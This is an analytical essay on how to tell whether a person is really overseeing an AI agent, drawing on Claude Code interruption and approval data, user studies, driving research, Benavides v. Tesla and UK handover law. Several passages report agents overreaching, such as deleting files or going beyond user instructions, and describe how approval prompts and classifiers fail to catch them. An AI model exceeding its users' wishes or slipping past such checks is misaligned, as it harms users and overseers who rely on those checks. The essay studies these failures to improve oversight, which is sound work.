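An intervention test counts a person as overseeing an agent if records show that they have stepped in recently. Nobody recorded where the mailing-list user was looking at 09:15, but the log shows that they approved a plan at 09:00 and corrected a step at 09:04.

The test is attractive because agent software can log the time of every intervention, so a company doesn't need a camera or anyone's word. An intervention is also better evidence of oversight than access is. Someone who corrects an agent has working controls, has noticed something about its work, and is willing to act. But the correction shows this only for the moment it was made. By 09:31 the user's correction was 27 minutes old, and anyone applying the test has to decide how long an intervention counts.

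### What counts as stepping in

What a recent intervention shows about oversight depends on the kind of intervention. When a person approves an action or answers a question, the agent has already stopped to wait for them, so the response shows receptivity but not monitoring. Interrupting an agent while it is working usually requires the person to notice something without a prompt. A correction shows that they also understood enough to want something different.

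Some corrections come too late to prevent anything. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, divides users' pushback into corrections, rejections (undoing or refusing the agent's work) and reports that something is broken. The log would have recorded a complaint from the mailing-list user at 09:45 as pushback, even though the emails had been sent long before.

People also step in when the agent has done nothing wrong. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people who each did 20 tasks with a web-browsing agent. Participants sometimes took over because the agent couldn't handle a drop-down menu or a captcha, which is more help with the task than oversight. Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups by how often, how much and when they intervened, and whether they then handed control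 back. One group hardly ever intervened, but the intervention counts don't show whether its members were watching contentedly or looking at something else.

Oversight does not always involve an intervention. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found that developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent, monitored it as it worked, and reviewed the results. Someone who sets limits well may have little to interrupt later.

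### Interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports how often people intervene when they use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The study divides sessions into turns. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20 percent of sessions ran on full auto-approve, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 percent of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9 percent among more experienced ones. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it happens, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. It takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of "some form of active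 monitoring".

It is reasonable to read a recent intervention as a sign of oversight, since people don't interrupt an agent they have forgotten about. But if experienced users interrupt more often, that doesn't necessarily mean they watch more closely. People who stop approving each step no longer catch mistakes at the approval stage, so they have more reasons to interrupt later.

Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 12 of every 100 turns. A newcomer who is asked to approve each action refuses seven of these mistakes at the prompt and interrupts the other five. An experienced user on auto-approve interrupts nine and misses three. In this invented example, the interruption rate rises from 5 to 9 percent of turns, as it does in Anthropic's data, but the share of mistakes caught falls from 100 to 75 percent. An interruption log can't show whether oversight improved, because it leaves out the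 mistakes nobody interrupted.

Anthropic offers other explanations too. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, and Claude Code's default settings at the time pushed newcomers towards approving each action. The experienced users were also unusually heavy users, who may have worked differently from the start. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out had averaged about five a day.

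The reasons for interrupting matter as well. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions and found that 32 percent supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent because the user had enough help to go on alone. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about why they intervene. 65 percent said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and only 34 percent said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. So frequent intervention may mean that someone is steering the agent attentively, but it doesn't show whether they would catch something dangerous.

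An average interruption rate also doesn't show what happened in a particular session. A rate of 9 percent could mean that every user interrupts 9 percent of turns, or that half the users interrupt 18 percent and the other half never interrupt.

### Seventy-three percent

Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls (single actions such as running a command) made by agents that other companies had built on Claude. About 73 percent appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Claude judged this from each call's context, because the researchers could not read the data themselves for privacy reasons.

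When Anthropic checked the method, Claude was nearly always right when it said that no human was involved, but it sometimes found a human where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. The estimates could also be too low, because a customer may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. "In the loop" includes many kinds of involvement here, so the figure doesn't show that anyone scrutinised the action.

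The overall figure is also an average over very different work. Human involvement appeared in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. Only 0.8 percent of all actions seemed irreversible; Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer. For the mailing list, how often people were involved in that 0.8 percent matters much more than the overall figure.

Anthropic concludes that effective oversight doesn't require approving every action, only "being in a position to intervene when it matters". This is close to Frankfurt's point that guidance doesn't require intervention. It is right but incomplete, because it doesn't specify what being in a position includes. If access is enough, the mailing-list user was overseeing at 09:31, and so was the company's administrator. Anthropic's advice to policymakers is better, because its test is whether people can effectively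 monitor as well as intervene. But Anthropic's data can't show whether a given user meets that test. The mailing-list user, who corrected a step and then switched to auto-approve, would have looked much like an experienced user changing their style of oversight.

### Approving without looking

Approvals are easier to count than interruptions, but they are weaker evidence that someone is overseeing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. A few months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 percent. By contrast, users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval.

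A perfect reviewer would approve 97 percent of commands if 97 percent were harmless, so a 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove that people are clicking without reading. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

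Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the dangerous command. Testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. That drop fits approval fatigue, though the testers who got through 50 prompts may have approved faster from the start. Anthropic had a reason to publish the result, because it was replacing manual approval with auto mode, in which an AI classifier checks each action and blocks the risky ones. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own code. Even so, 86 percent of them approved a plainly dangerous command, so an approval is very poor evidence that anyone has read the command.

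The classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, agreed that this was better than asking people to keep clicking, but pointed out that it still let 11 percent through. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17 percent of a small set of 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

People do better when they can understand the request. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. The prompts described each action in plain language. Participants who had to decide on every action refused 60 percent of the excessive ones and approved the rest. Some of those approvals may have been deliberate. Most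 participants, for example, let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but which does little harm. That explanation is less plausible for the roughly one third who let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

Yan had another group write rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They mostly chose "ask me", so they still had to decide case by case. They saw fewer prompts but approved 67 percent of the excessive actions they were asked about, so asking people less often evidently doesn't guarantee that they will check each request more carefully.

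Prompts for coding agents are often much less clear than Yan's. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that showed a command but not its effect, such as an instruction to run a script whose contents they couldn't see.

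Wu and colleagues found that 61 percent of developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote also said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among the other developers it was 67 percent, and the difference could easily be chance. A company that finds thoughtful comments on an agent's code therefore shouldn't assume that whoever wrote them also read the agent's commands.

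Nor should it treat a long run of approvals as a standing wish. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and not preference. (Whether such a click satisfies a legal duty of human review is a separate matter.)

Claude Code's records are also coming to contain fewer approvals by users. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Auto mode's classifier now makes most approval decisions, and the user gets manual prompts again only if it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

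### When the agent asks

An agent can also stop on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Of its stops, 35 percent were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 13 percent to clarify a vague request, and 11 percent to seek approval or confirmation.

Anthropic calls these stops an important kind of oversight. They are useful, and choosing between two approaches takes more thought than clicking "approve". But the agent decides when they happen, so a log with ten questions and ten quick answers looks like close collaboration even if the person never looked at the work without being asked. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

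OpenAI relied heavily on stops like these for Operator. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from the agent's mistakes by about 90 percent. Operator's 92 percent score for asking when it should concerns only the agent's behaviour. The risk estimate also depends on the person, because asking prevents a mistake only if the person notices it and says no. If we count all mistakes equally,

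share of mistakes prevented = share the agent asks about × share of those the person catches

If the agent puts 92 percent of mistakes in front of people, they have to catch about 98 percent of those (0.90 ÷ 0.92) to achieve a 90 percent reduction. The reduction would be about 55 percent if they caught 60 percent, as Yan's participants did, and about 12.5 percent if they caught 13.6 percent, as Anthropic's testers did.

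Neither group was using Operator, and Operator's users probably had an easier job, because a wrong email recipient is easier to spot than a shell command that will delete the wrong folder. Still, 98 percent would be remarkable vigilance, and the 92 percent figure is no reason to expect it.

### Twenty quiet turns

Suppose an attentive user interrupts an agent in 9 percent of turns, using Anthropic's average for experienced users, and an inattentive user never does. At first we don't know which kind of user we have, so we give each a probability of one half. The user then goes 20 turns without interrupting.

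- The chance of this with an attentive user is 0.91²⁰ ≈ 0.15.
- The chance with an inattentive user is 1.
- The probability that the user is attentive is therefore 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 1) ≈ 0.13.

So here silence is fairly strong evidence that nobody is watching. But suppose the agent is more reliable, so that an attentive user needs to interrupt only 1 percent of turns. The chance that an attentive user stays quiet for 20 turns is then 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, and the probability that the user is attentive falls only from 50 to 45 percent. It would take about 188 quiet turns to lower that probability to 13 percent.

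We therefore learn least from a lack of interventions when the agent is reliable, which is also when people are most tempted to stop watching. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the staff's interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Either a better agent or less attentive staff would produce that fall.

The calculation assumes that each turn has the same, independent chance of an interruption, but in real sessions mistakes cluster in difficult work. Suppose an attentive user interrupts 18 percent of turns in the half of sessions that are hard and none in the half that are easy. The average is still 9 percent, but after 20 quiet turns the probability that the user is attentive is now 34 percent instead of 13 percent, because the session may just have been easy.

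The same reasoning applies to approvals. Suppose a careful reader refuses 3 percent of prompts, a careless one refuses none, and the person is equally likely to be either. After 20 approvals in a row, there is a 35 percent chance that the person is reading. A single refusal would show that they were, at least for that prompt.

### Planting an error

When an agent rarely makes mistakes, a company can plant an error, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command, so that it knows there was something to catch. Suppose an attentive person catches 60 percent of planted errors and an inattentive one catches 5 percent. Starting again from even odds, one miss lowers the probability that the person is attentive to 30 percent, and one catch raises it to 92 percent. With a reliable agent, a single planted error is more informative than 20 quiet turns.

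A planted error tests oversight only if it appears where the person is supposed to be looking. A fake permission prompt can't test someone who uses auto-approve, so the test would have to be a fake log entry or a flaw in the finished work.

Someone who misses a defect may still have been trying to find it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python tasks to do with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks didn't reveal. People fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 attempts, although in 65 of those attempts they did at least one check beyond the compulsory one. Often they reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own code. They were confident or very confident in the result in 34 of the 43 attempts where they missed the defect.

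A log of interventions would have been a poor guide to who was overseeing well. People who fixed the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. They also went without typing for 62 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent. Presumably they were reading and thinking, which the log would show as inactivity.

Dissanayake and colleagues also have some evidence on how long renewed scrutiny lasts. In other tasks, a failed check showed people that the agent's code was wrong. When the next task contained a hidden defect, people fixed 12 of 24 such defects. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The second result comes from just six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but it is plausible that a single success is enough to make people relax.

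If so, the user's correction at 09:04 had probably stopped making them more careful well before 09:31, because the agent had given them no further reason for concern. A harmless fake log entry at 09:25, announcing a message to the whole list, would have better tested whether anyone was still overseeing the agent.

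## Does it matter what the person intends, or takes their role to be?

A fake log entry at 09:25 could have tested whether the mailing-list user was still noticing things, but not what they thought their job was. If asked afterwards, they would probably say that the agent was their responsibility, that they had meant to watch it, and that they hadn't expected trouble. All three claims may be true, and each bears differently on whether they were overseeing the agent.

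### Four states of mind

A person can know that they are the overseer, accept the role, mean to intervene if necessary, and believe that it won't be necessary. Someone who starts an agent they trust will often do all four, but each can occur without the others:

- **Knowing.** An employee finds her name on a rota as the agent's overseer for the night. She tells her manager that she won't do it, expects the agent to go wrong, and has no intention of stopping it.
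- **Accepting.** A man agreed last month to look after a colleague's agent whenever the colleague was away. The colleague left this morning without telling him, so he doesn't know that the job is now his, and he isn't thinking about the agent at all.
- **Meaning to intervene.** A visitor sees an agent tidying folders on somebody else's screen. It looks unreliable to her, and she decides to press stop if it touches the payroll. It isn't her job, and she hasn't offered to do it.
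- **Believing that intervention won't be needed.** The salesman who sold the agent is sure that it will run perfectly. He has no part in overseeing it and wouldn't step in.

Only the visitor protects against errors, and only while she is standing there. But if the payroll disappeared, the company would want to speak to the employee on the rota first.

A person can believe they won't need to intervene and still sincerely intend to do so if necessary. But they won't act on that intention until they judge that intervention is necessary. The high-trust drivers on the test track seem to have been in this position, since they saw the obstacle but waited for the car to deal with it. An overseer can therefore have the fitting intentions that Sterz and colleagues require and still let an error through because they are sure that the agent is handling it.

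### Watching "with a view to" stepping in

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes a person's purpose part of its definition of autonomous travel. Under section 1, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment is controlling it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving of the vehicle".

The definition requires the same person to be paying attention and to be doing so in order to step in immediately if needed. A passenger who studies every junction because she is curious about how the car copes may see as much as a professional safety driver, but the car is still travelling autonomously because she isn't watching in order to step in. The same is true of an engineer who watches in order to improve next month's software, even though his purpose is practical. A man who intends to grab the wheel in an emergency but has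 fallen asleep doesn't meet the definition either, because he isn't monitoring the car.

This has the odd result that two identical cars on the same road can differ in whether they are travelling autonomously, just because of what the people in the front seats have in mind. A police officer at the roadside could hardly apply such a rule. The Act mostly avoids the problem because its self-driving test concerns what the car is capable of, so the result is the same even if a nervous owner watches anyway.

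The definition also works quite well for software agents. At 09:31 the mailing-list user still had the purpose but wasn't monitoring. If a colleague had been reading the same log then out of curiosity, the agent would still have had no overseer.

Someone watching out of curiosity can quickly acquire a purpose. A passenger who sees a child step into the road will shout, whatever her reason for watching. She provides some protection, but no one should count on it, because she may stop watching whenever she gets bored.

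### Being wrong about one's role

People can also be mistaken about what their job is. Researchers call it mode confusion when a driver is unsure or wrong about which automated mode the car is in. Studies have found that some drivers thought the automation was on when it was off, and others thought the reverse.

Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025), in *Mind Over Matter*, put 16 drivers on a highway near Gothenburg in a car with two automated modes. One was Level 2, which the driver had to supervise. The other appeared to be Level 3, which needs no supervision, but a person hidden in the back seat was driving. The researchers explained both modes to the drivers beforehand, yet still counted 25 cases of mode confusion among eight of them.

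Some drivers mistakenly let go of the wheel in the mode that needed supervision, which left nobody properly overseeing the car. Others made the opposite mistake and kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road in the mode that didn't need supervision, which is safer but defeats the purpose of the system. One participant said, "I consider myself responsible 100% of the time." Several gave legal reasons for thinking so, and they may have confused being accountable for the car with having to watch it, two things an overseer should distinguish.

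In two cases, drivers responded to a request to take over by adjusting their hands on the wheel instead of pressing the buttons that would have given them control. They thought they just hadn't been holding the wheel properly. This mistake is worrying because a person who believes they are already doing their part has no reason to do more.

Novakazi and colleagues also redesigned the interface to make the driver's responsibilities more explicit, but drivers still got confused. There were 15 cases of confusion with the new design and 10 with the old one. The study had too few drivers to show that the new design was worse, but the result supports the researchers' view that people already have ideas about automation when they get into the car, and that a dashboard display doesn't easily change them.

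What people hear about a system beforehand can matter more than its capabilities. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, tested this with 96 drivers in the United States. They varied how capable a modified car's steering assistance was and, separately, whether training led drivers to expect a lot or a little from it. All the drivers were supposed to supervise the car.

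On public roads, drivers whose training had raised their expectations of the car had about three times the odds of keeping their hands off the wheel most of the time, though the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a ninefold one. The car's real capability made no detectable difference.

In the test-track experiment, the car either drifted out of its lane or came up behind a slow vehicle that had been hidden from view. Neither the training nor the car's capability detectably changed how long it took to resolve the situation, so the experiment doesn't show that high expectations made drivers slower in an emergency. Several drivers who were looking ahead didn't brake for the slow vehicle, and told the researchers that they wanted to "see what the car would do". They knew what was happening and could have braked, but chose to watch instead.

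The surprise led people to keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more, though their stated trust in the system didn't fall significantly. Russell and colleagues point out that each driver had only one four-hour session, so the effect of the training might well fade as people get to know a car.

There seems to be no equivalent experiment yet with users of AI agents, although agents have modes too. Someone who has used a coding agent that asked before every command might not realise that a new default lets a classifier approve most of them. The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who reviewed code carefully but approved some actions without a close look may sincerely believe they are overseeing the agent, when they are only overseeing its code. A useful experiment would give two groups the same agent, tell one group that it always asks before sending anything, and compare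 how often each group opens the log.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A crash in Florida led to a long legal fight over what the driver knew, what he believed, and who was responsible for the gap between the two. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so he was supposed to supervise it. It had limited the car to 45 miles an hour, but he was pressing the accelerator and doing 62. When he dropped his phone and reached down for it, the car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

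McGee testified that he had known before the crash that Autopilot didn't make the car self-driving, and that it was up to him to notice stop signs. But he also said he had thought that if there was a parked car, the Tesla "would stop and not hit it". So he knew and accepted, at least in words, that supervising the car was his job, while believing he wouldn't be needed in this kind of emergency.

His belief applied to only part of what went wrong. He knew the car wouldn't stop at the sign, and if he had stopped there himself, he would not have reached the Tahoe.

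Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause. It said that an attentive driver would have avoided the crash, and that people were dropping their phones and running stop signs long before Autopilot existed. The car had also displayed an alert that its cruise control wouldn't brake while McGee pressed the accelerator. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have crashed the same way without Autopilot. One of them, Mary Cummings, thought that Autopilot had made him complacent and confused, but she had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers.

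The plaintiffs replied that his carelessness was foreseeable and that Tesla's design had encouraged it. According to the owner's manual, Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers use it on country roads like this one. The car detected the Tahoe and a pedestrian but didn't brake or sound a warning. In the three months McGee had owned the car, he had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut off because he wasn't paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and switched it on again.

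The plaintiffs could also point to NHTSA's conclusion that Autopilot's controls didn't do enough to keep drivers attentive and that its name suggested they weren't in control. In Tesla's own survey in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 percent, thought the car could drive itself. Either side could use that figure, because most drivers understood the system, but 7 percent of a large fleet is a lot of people who don't know they are supposed to be supervising.

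In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom let the claims about defective design and inadequate warnings go to a jury. She wrote that McGee's admissions didn't automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025). In August the jury put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensatory damages was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages (Michigan Public, 2025). McGee wasn't a defendant. The plaintiffs had sued him separately and settled (Fortune, 2025).

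Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and Tesla appealed. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have since asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page (2026).

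The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that manufacturers are not insurers against every misuse of their products. It says Tesla had no duty to warn drivers to watch the road, because everyone knows they have to. It adds that the plaintiffs wanted extra safeguards only because the car had Autopilot. By that reasoning, Tesla could have limited its liability by leaving out driver assistance altogether, which the brief says would make roads less safe.

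The point about incentives is serious, but the point about obviousness is weaker, because nobody disputed that McGee knew he had to watch the road. The dispute was over his belief that the car would save him if he didn't, and telling a driver again that he is responsible does little to correct that belief. The brief says Tesla's warnings addressed the belief too, by explaining that Autopilot wouldn't prevent a crash when the driver was accelerating and the hazard was outside the lane. But Stempel reports that Bloom thought drivers might struggle to find the warnings in a manual on the car's touchscreen.

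McGee plainly wasn't watching when he reached for his phone. The jury didn't have to decide whether he was overseeing the car at that moment, and the 67 percent of the fault it assigned him doesn't measure that. The split makes sense if supervising was still his job and he neglected it, while Tesla made it too easy for him to believe that doing so was safe.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little real control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, the person protects the system and the company behind it.

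Suppose a company requires an employee to approve 500 agent actions an hour, or about one every seven seconds. She approves one that wipes a customer's account, and the company announces that a human reviewer made an error. She did, but the company designed the job so that somebody was bound to make that error.

Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in Tempe, is a harder case. She took the criminal blame for failing at a job that people are known to do badly, but she could have put her phone down and watched the road.

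McGee fits the idea even less well. He admitted that a driver watching the road could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which at 62 miles an hour gave him about 11 seconds. He also had his foot on the accelerator. His role did not shield Tesla from a $243 million judgment.

One reply to Elish is that a person who accepts a role should answer for it, and not only because they gave their word. When somebody says "I'll watch it", other people stop watching, which is partly why pilots confirm aloud who has the controls. A person who accepts the job and then neglects it can therefore leave an agent worse supervised than if they had refused.

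But accepting a role counts for much less if the person didn't know what it involved or couldn't have done it. It might be fair to criticize the employee with 500 approvals an hour for not telling anyone that the job was impossible, but it would be unfair to blame her for missing one particular action in seven seconds. If she would have lost her job for complaining, even the milder criticism seems harsh. The mailing-list user has no such excuse, because they chose auto-approve themselves at 09:10, with working controls and nobody hurrying them.

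### What "I meant to keep an eye on it" is worth

An obvious objection to relying on intention is that it is easy to claim and hard to prove. After the 4,000 emails, a user who had been about to check the log and one who had forgotten that the agent existed would both say they had meant to monitor it, and both might believe it. McGee's testimony about what he had expected has a similar weakness, because he gave it after the crash, when the expectation helped to spread the blame. His admission that watching was his job is more credible because it did not help him.

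But courts regularly infer what people intended from what they did, and we can do the same here. The 23 strikeouts are better evidence of how firmly McGee meant to supervise his car than anything he said later. A mailing-list user who seriously meant to watch might have set a timer, kept the log open beside the call, or warned the others about a possible interruption. Nothing in the example suggests that the user did any of these.

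Their intention was also too vague to have much effect. Someone who means to "keep an eye on it" hasn't decided when to look, so they can go eleven minutes without looking and still feel that they are going to. If they had planned to check the log every two minutes, they would know by the third minute that they had failed.

A person's duty to oversee an agent also shouldn't depend on whether they mean to intervene, because they could then escape the duty by deciding to ignore the agent. The employee on the rota shouldn't be able to get out of her shift that way. Whether the job was hers depends more on what she knew and had agreed to than on her intentions, which matter more in deciding whether anyone was doing it.

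Meaning to keep an eye on the agent doesn't change the verdict at 09:31, because the user wasn't watching and had no alert to bring the email to their attention. The intention does affect how we should describe the lapse, because the user was neglecting a job they still took to be theirs.

The user's intention would also have mattered if there had been an alert. Another user might have decided at 09:20 to let the agent finish, whatever happened. Without an alert, the two users would have looked exactly alike at 09:31, and the emails would have gone out in both cases. But if the mail system had held the messages and rung their phones, the user who meant to monitor the agent would probably have left the call to look, and the other would have silenced the phone.

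## When does oversight begin and end?

The mailing-list user was no longer overseeing the agent by 09:31, but it is hard to say exactly when they stopped. They switched on auto-approve at 09:10, turned to a video call at 09:20, and never told anyone they had stopped watching. It is just as hard to say when they started again. When they looked back at 09:45, they could have pressed stop at once but would have needed longer to work out what the agent had done.

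Car researchers, lawmakers and flight instructors have all had to decide when control passes from one party to another, and they chose different moments.

### The stages of a handover

Wintersberger, Green and Riener (2017), in *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?*, divide the passing of control from an automated car to its driver into stages:

- Preparation: the car works out that it will need the driver, and how much warning to give.
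- Perception: the driver notices the signal.
- Suspension: the driver puts aside whatever else they were doing, physically and mentally.
- Sufficient handover: the driver is physically able to steer and control the speed.
- Full handover: the driver also understands the situation and is fit to deal with it.

Suppose a self-driving car signals its driver to take over while they are eating noodles with their seat turned away from the wheel. The driver notices the signal after one second, has put down the noodles and turned the seat after six, and is holding the wheel after seven. After 12 seconds they have checked the mirrors and seen that a lorry is about to pull out in front of them. The handover took seven seconds if it ends when the driver can steer, and 12 if it ends when they understand the traffic around them. Most experiments on takeover time use roughly the earlier endpoint.

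Wintersberger and colleagues think a driver is truly in control only at the later point, which is much harder to observe. They suggest checking whether the driver has looked at the road and mirrors, or is holding a steady speed and position, but they don't say how steady the driving has to be. Looking also doesn't prove that a driver understands the situation, since some drivers stared at an obstacle and still hit it.

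Someone overseeing an agent can stop it in moments, but understanding its work can take an hour, so the gap between the two points can be far longer than five seconds.

The amount of warning also matters. A car can schedule a handover for a planned motorway exit, while faded lane markings may force one at short notice. However, a driver who gets the signal too early may ignore it. Likewise, an agent that will need approval for a newsletter at 11:00 could notify its overseer at 10:50, but probably shouldn't at 08:00.

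Control can also pass from the driver to the car, which Wintersberger and colleagues call a handback. The driver or the car switches on the automation, the automation takes control, and the driver then turns to other activities. Control can shift gradually, as it did in the mailing-list user's handback. They stopped approving actions at 09:10 but didn't turn to something else until 09:20.

A car could also take back control on its own, for instance because the driver is having a seizure or is about to crash. Wintersberger and colleagues doubt that drivers would accept this, but think it might sometimes be necessary. An agent that took control back from its user would be more worrying, because the user might have taken over to correct it.

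### How British law moves the duty

British law has to specify who is responsible at each moment, even if the driver's attention returns gradually. According to the official *Explanatory Notes* (2024) to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a driver becomes a user-in-charge when they switch on an authorised self-driving feature. From then on, they don't have to monitor the road. If the car needs them to take control, it issues a transition demand, which gives them a set period to do so under section 7 of the Act. The car must keep driving itself safely and legally during that period, and must signal again when it ends.

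Suppose the period is ten seconds and the person is reading. Under section 47 of the Act, they are immune from prosecution for the way the car drives while they are its user-in-charge. If they take the wheel after six seconds, they become the driver at that moment. If they do nothing, section 48 ends their immunity after ten seconds, and they can be guilty of an offence because of what the car does next, even though they haven't touched anything.

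Failing to respond isn't an offence in itself. The Law Commissions, which proposed this arrangement in *Automated vehicles*, said the consequences should depend on what happens next. If the car parks itself safely and legally, nobody has committed an offence. If it stops in a motorway lane, the person may be guilty of stopping there unnecessarily. Section 48 restores their protection if the offence happens because the car fails to handle the missed handover as its authorisation requires.

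The immunity can also continue after the handover. The Law Commissions imagined a car that turns the wrong way into a one-way street just before a person takes over, so that the person is driving illegally only because of the car's mistake. The Commissions first proposed a defence for drivers who could not have avoided the offence. Critics replied that someone who looks up from another activity to find a crash seconds away may do worse than a driver who has been watching all along, and the Commissions agreed. Under section 47, the person now keeps the immunity for the effects of what the car did earlier, unless their own driving after the handover also contributed by falling below the standard reasonably expected of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances. This makes some allowance for a person who has reached the sufficient stage of a handover but not the full one.

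Under section 49, a user-in-charge who leaves, as in the example of climbing into the back seat, is still legally the driver until someone else takes over or the feature is off. They may be worse off than before, because section 47 protects a person who is the user-in-charge at the time, and by its wording, someone in the back seat no longer is.

A legal duty can begin without the person doing anything, and they can't end it by walking away. The rule against walking away is easy to defend, since otherwise anyone could escape responsibility by changing seats. Imposing a duty on someone who has done nothing is harsher, and it is fair only if they had a real chance to respond. In *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence from December 2025, the Department for Transport says that a user-in-charge must be awake. It also expects the car's built-in screen to switch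 off when a transition demand begins, which would interrupt any film they were watching on it.

How long the person will have is still undecided. The Act sets no figure, and the Department asked whether to adopt a minimum like the ten seconds in the United Nations rules. The government had not published a response by 28 July 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons.

Some people can't respond, however much time they have. The Law Commissions discussed a user-in-charge who suffers a heart attack or stroke during the transition period. They thought the law on medical emergencies in England and Wales usually produces the right result, but in an odd way. One diabetic defendant who had taken insulin but not eaten could plead that he had acted involuntarily, while another who had failed to take his insulin had to plead insanity. The Commissions recommended a specific defence for Scotland, but the Act's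 sections on users-in-charge don't include one.

Someone who sleeps through a transition demand takes on a driver's responsibilities when the transition period ends, but they aren't overseeing the car, because they still don't know what it is doing.

### "I have the flight controls"

Training aircraft have two sets of controls, so an instructor and a learner can each believe that the other is flying. The US Federal Aviation Administration says that such misunderstandings have caused many accidents. To hand over the controls, it recommends that the instructor say "You have the flight controls", the learner answer "I have the flight controls", and the instructor repeat the first sentence. They should also look to check that the right person is holding the controls.

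To give the controls back, the learner follows the same procedure and keeps flying until the instructor confirms. Under the British Act, by contrast, the duty eventually passes to the person asked to take over, even if they don't answer. The difference is reasonable, because a learner can usually keep flying for a few more seconds, whereas a car often issues a transition demand because it is about to reach a situation it can't handle.

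In an emergency, a flight instructor doesn't have to wait for the learner's answer before taking the controls. The FAA's *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995) tells instructors to take them when necessary and calmly announce that they have done so. It warns that anxious learners can be incredibly strong, and that the two may end up fighting over the aircraft if the learner doesn't let go. The same rules would suit agents. A user should be able to stop an agent without its agreement, but shouldn't be able to stop overseeing it until somebody else has agreed to take on that job.

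Under the guidance, instructors should also guard the controls at all times while the learner flies. An instructor who hands over the flying is still supervising, like the driving instructor who never touches the spare brake, and only another instructor could take over the supervision.

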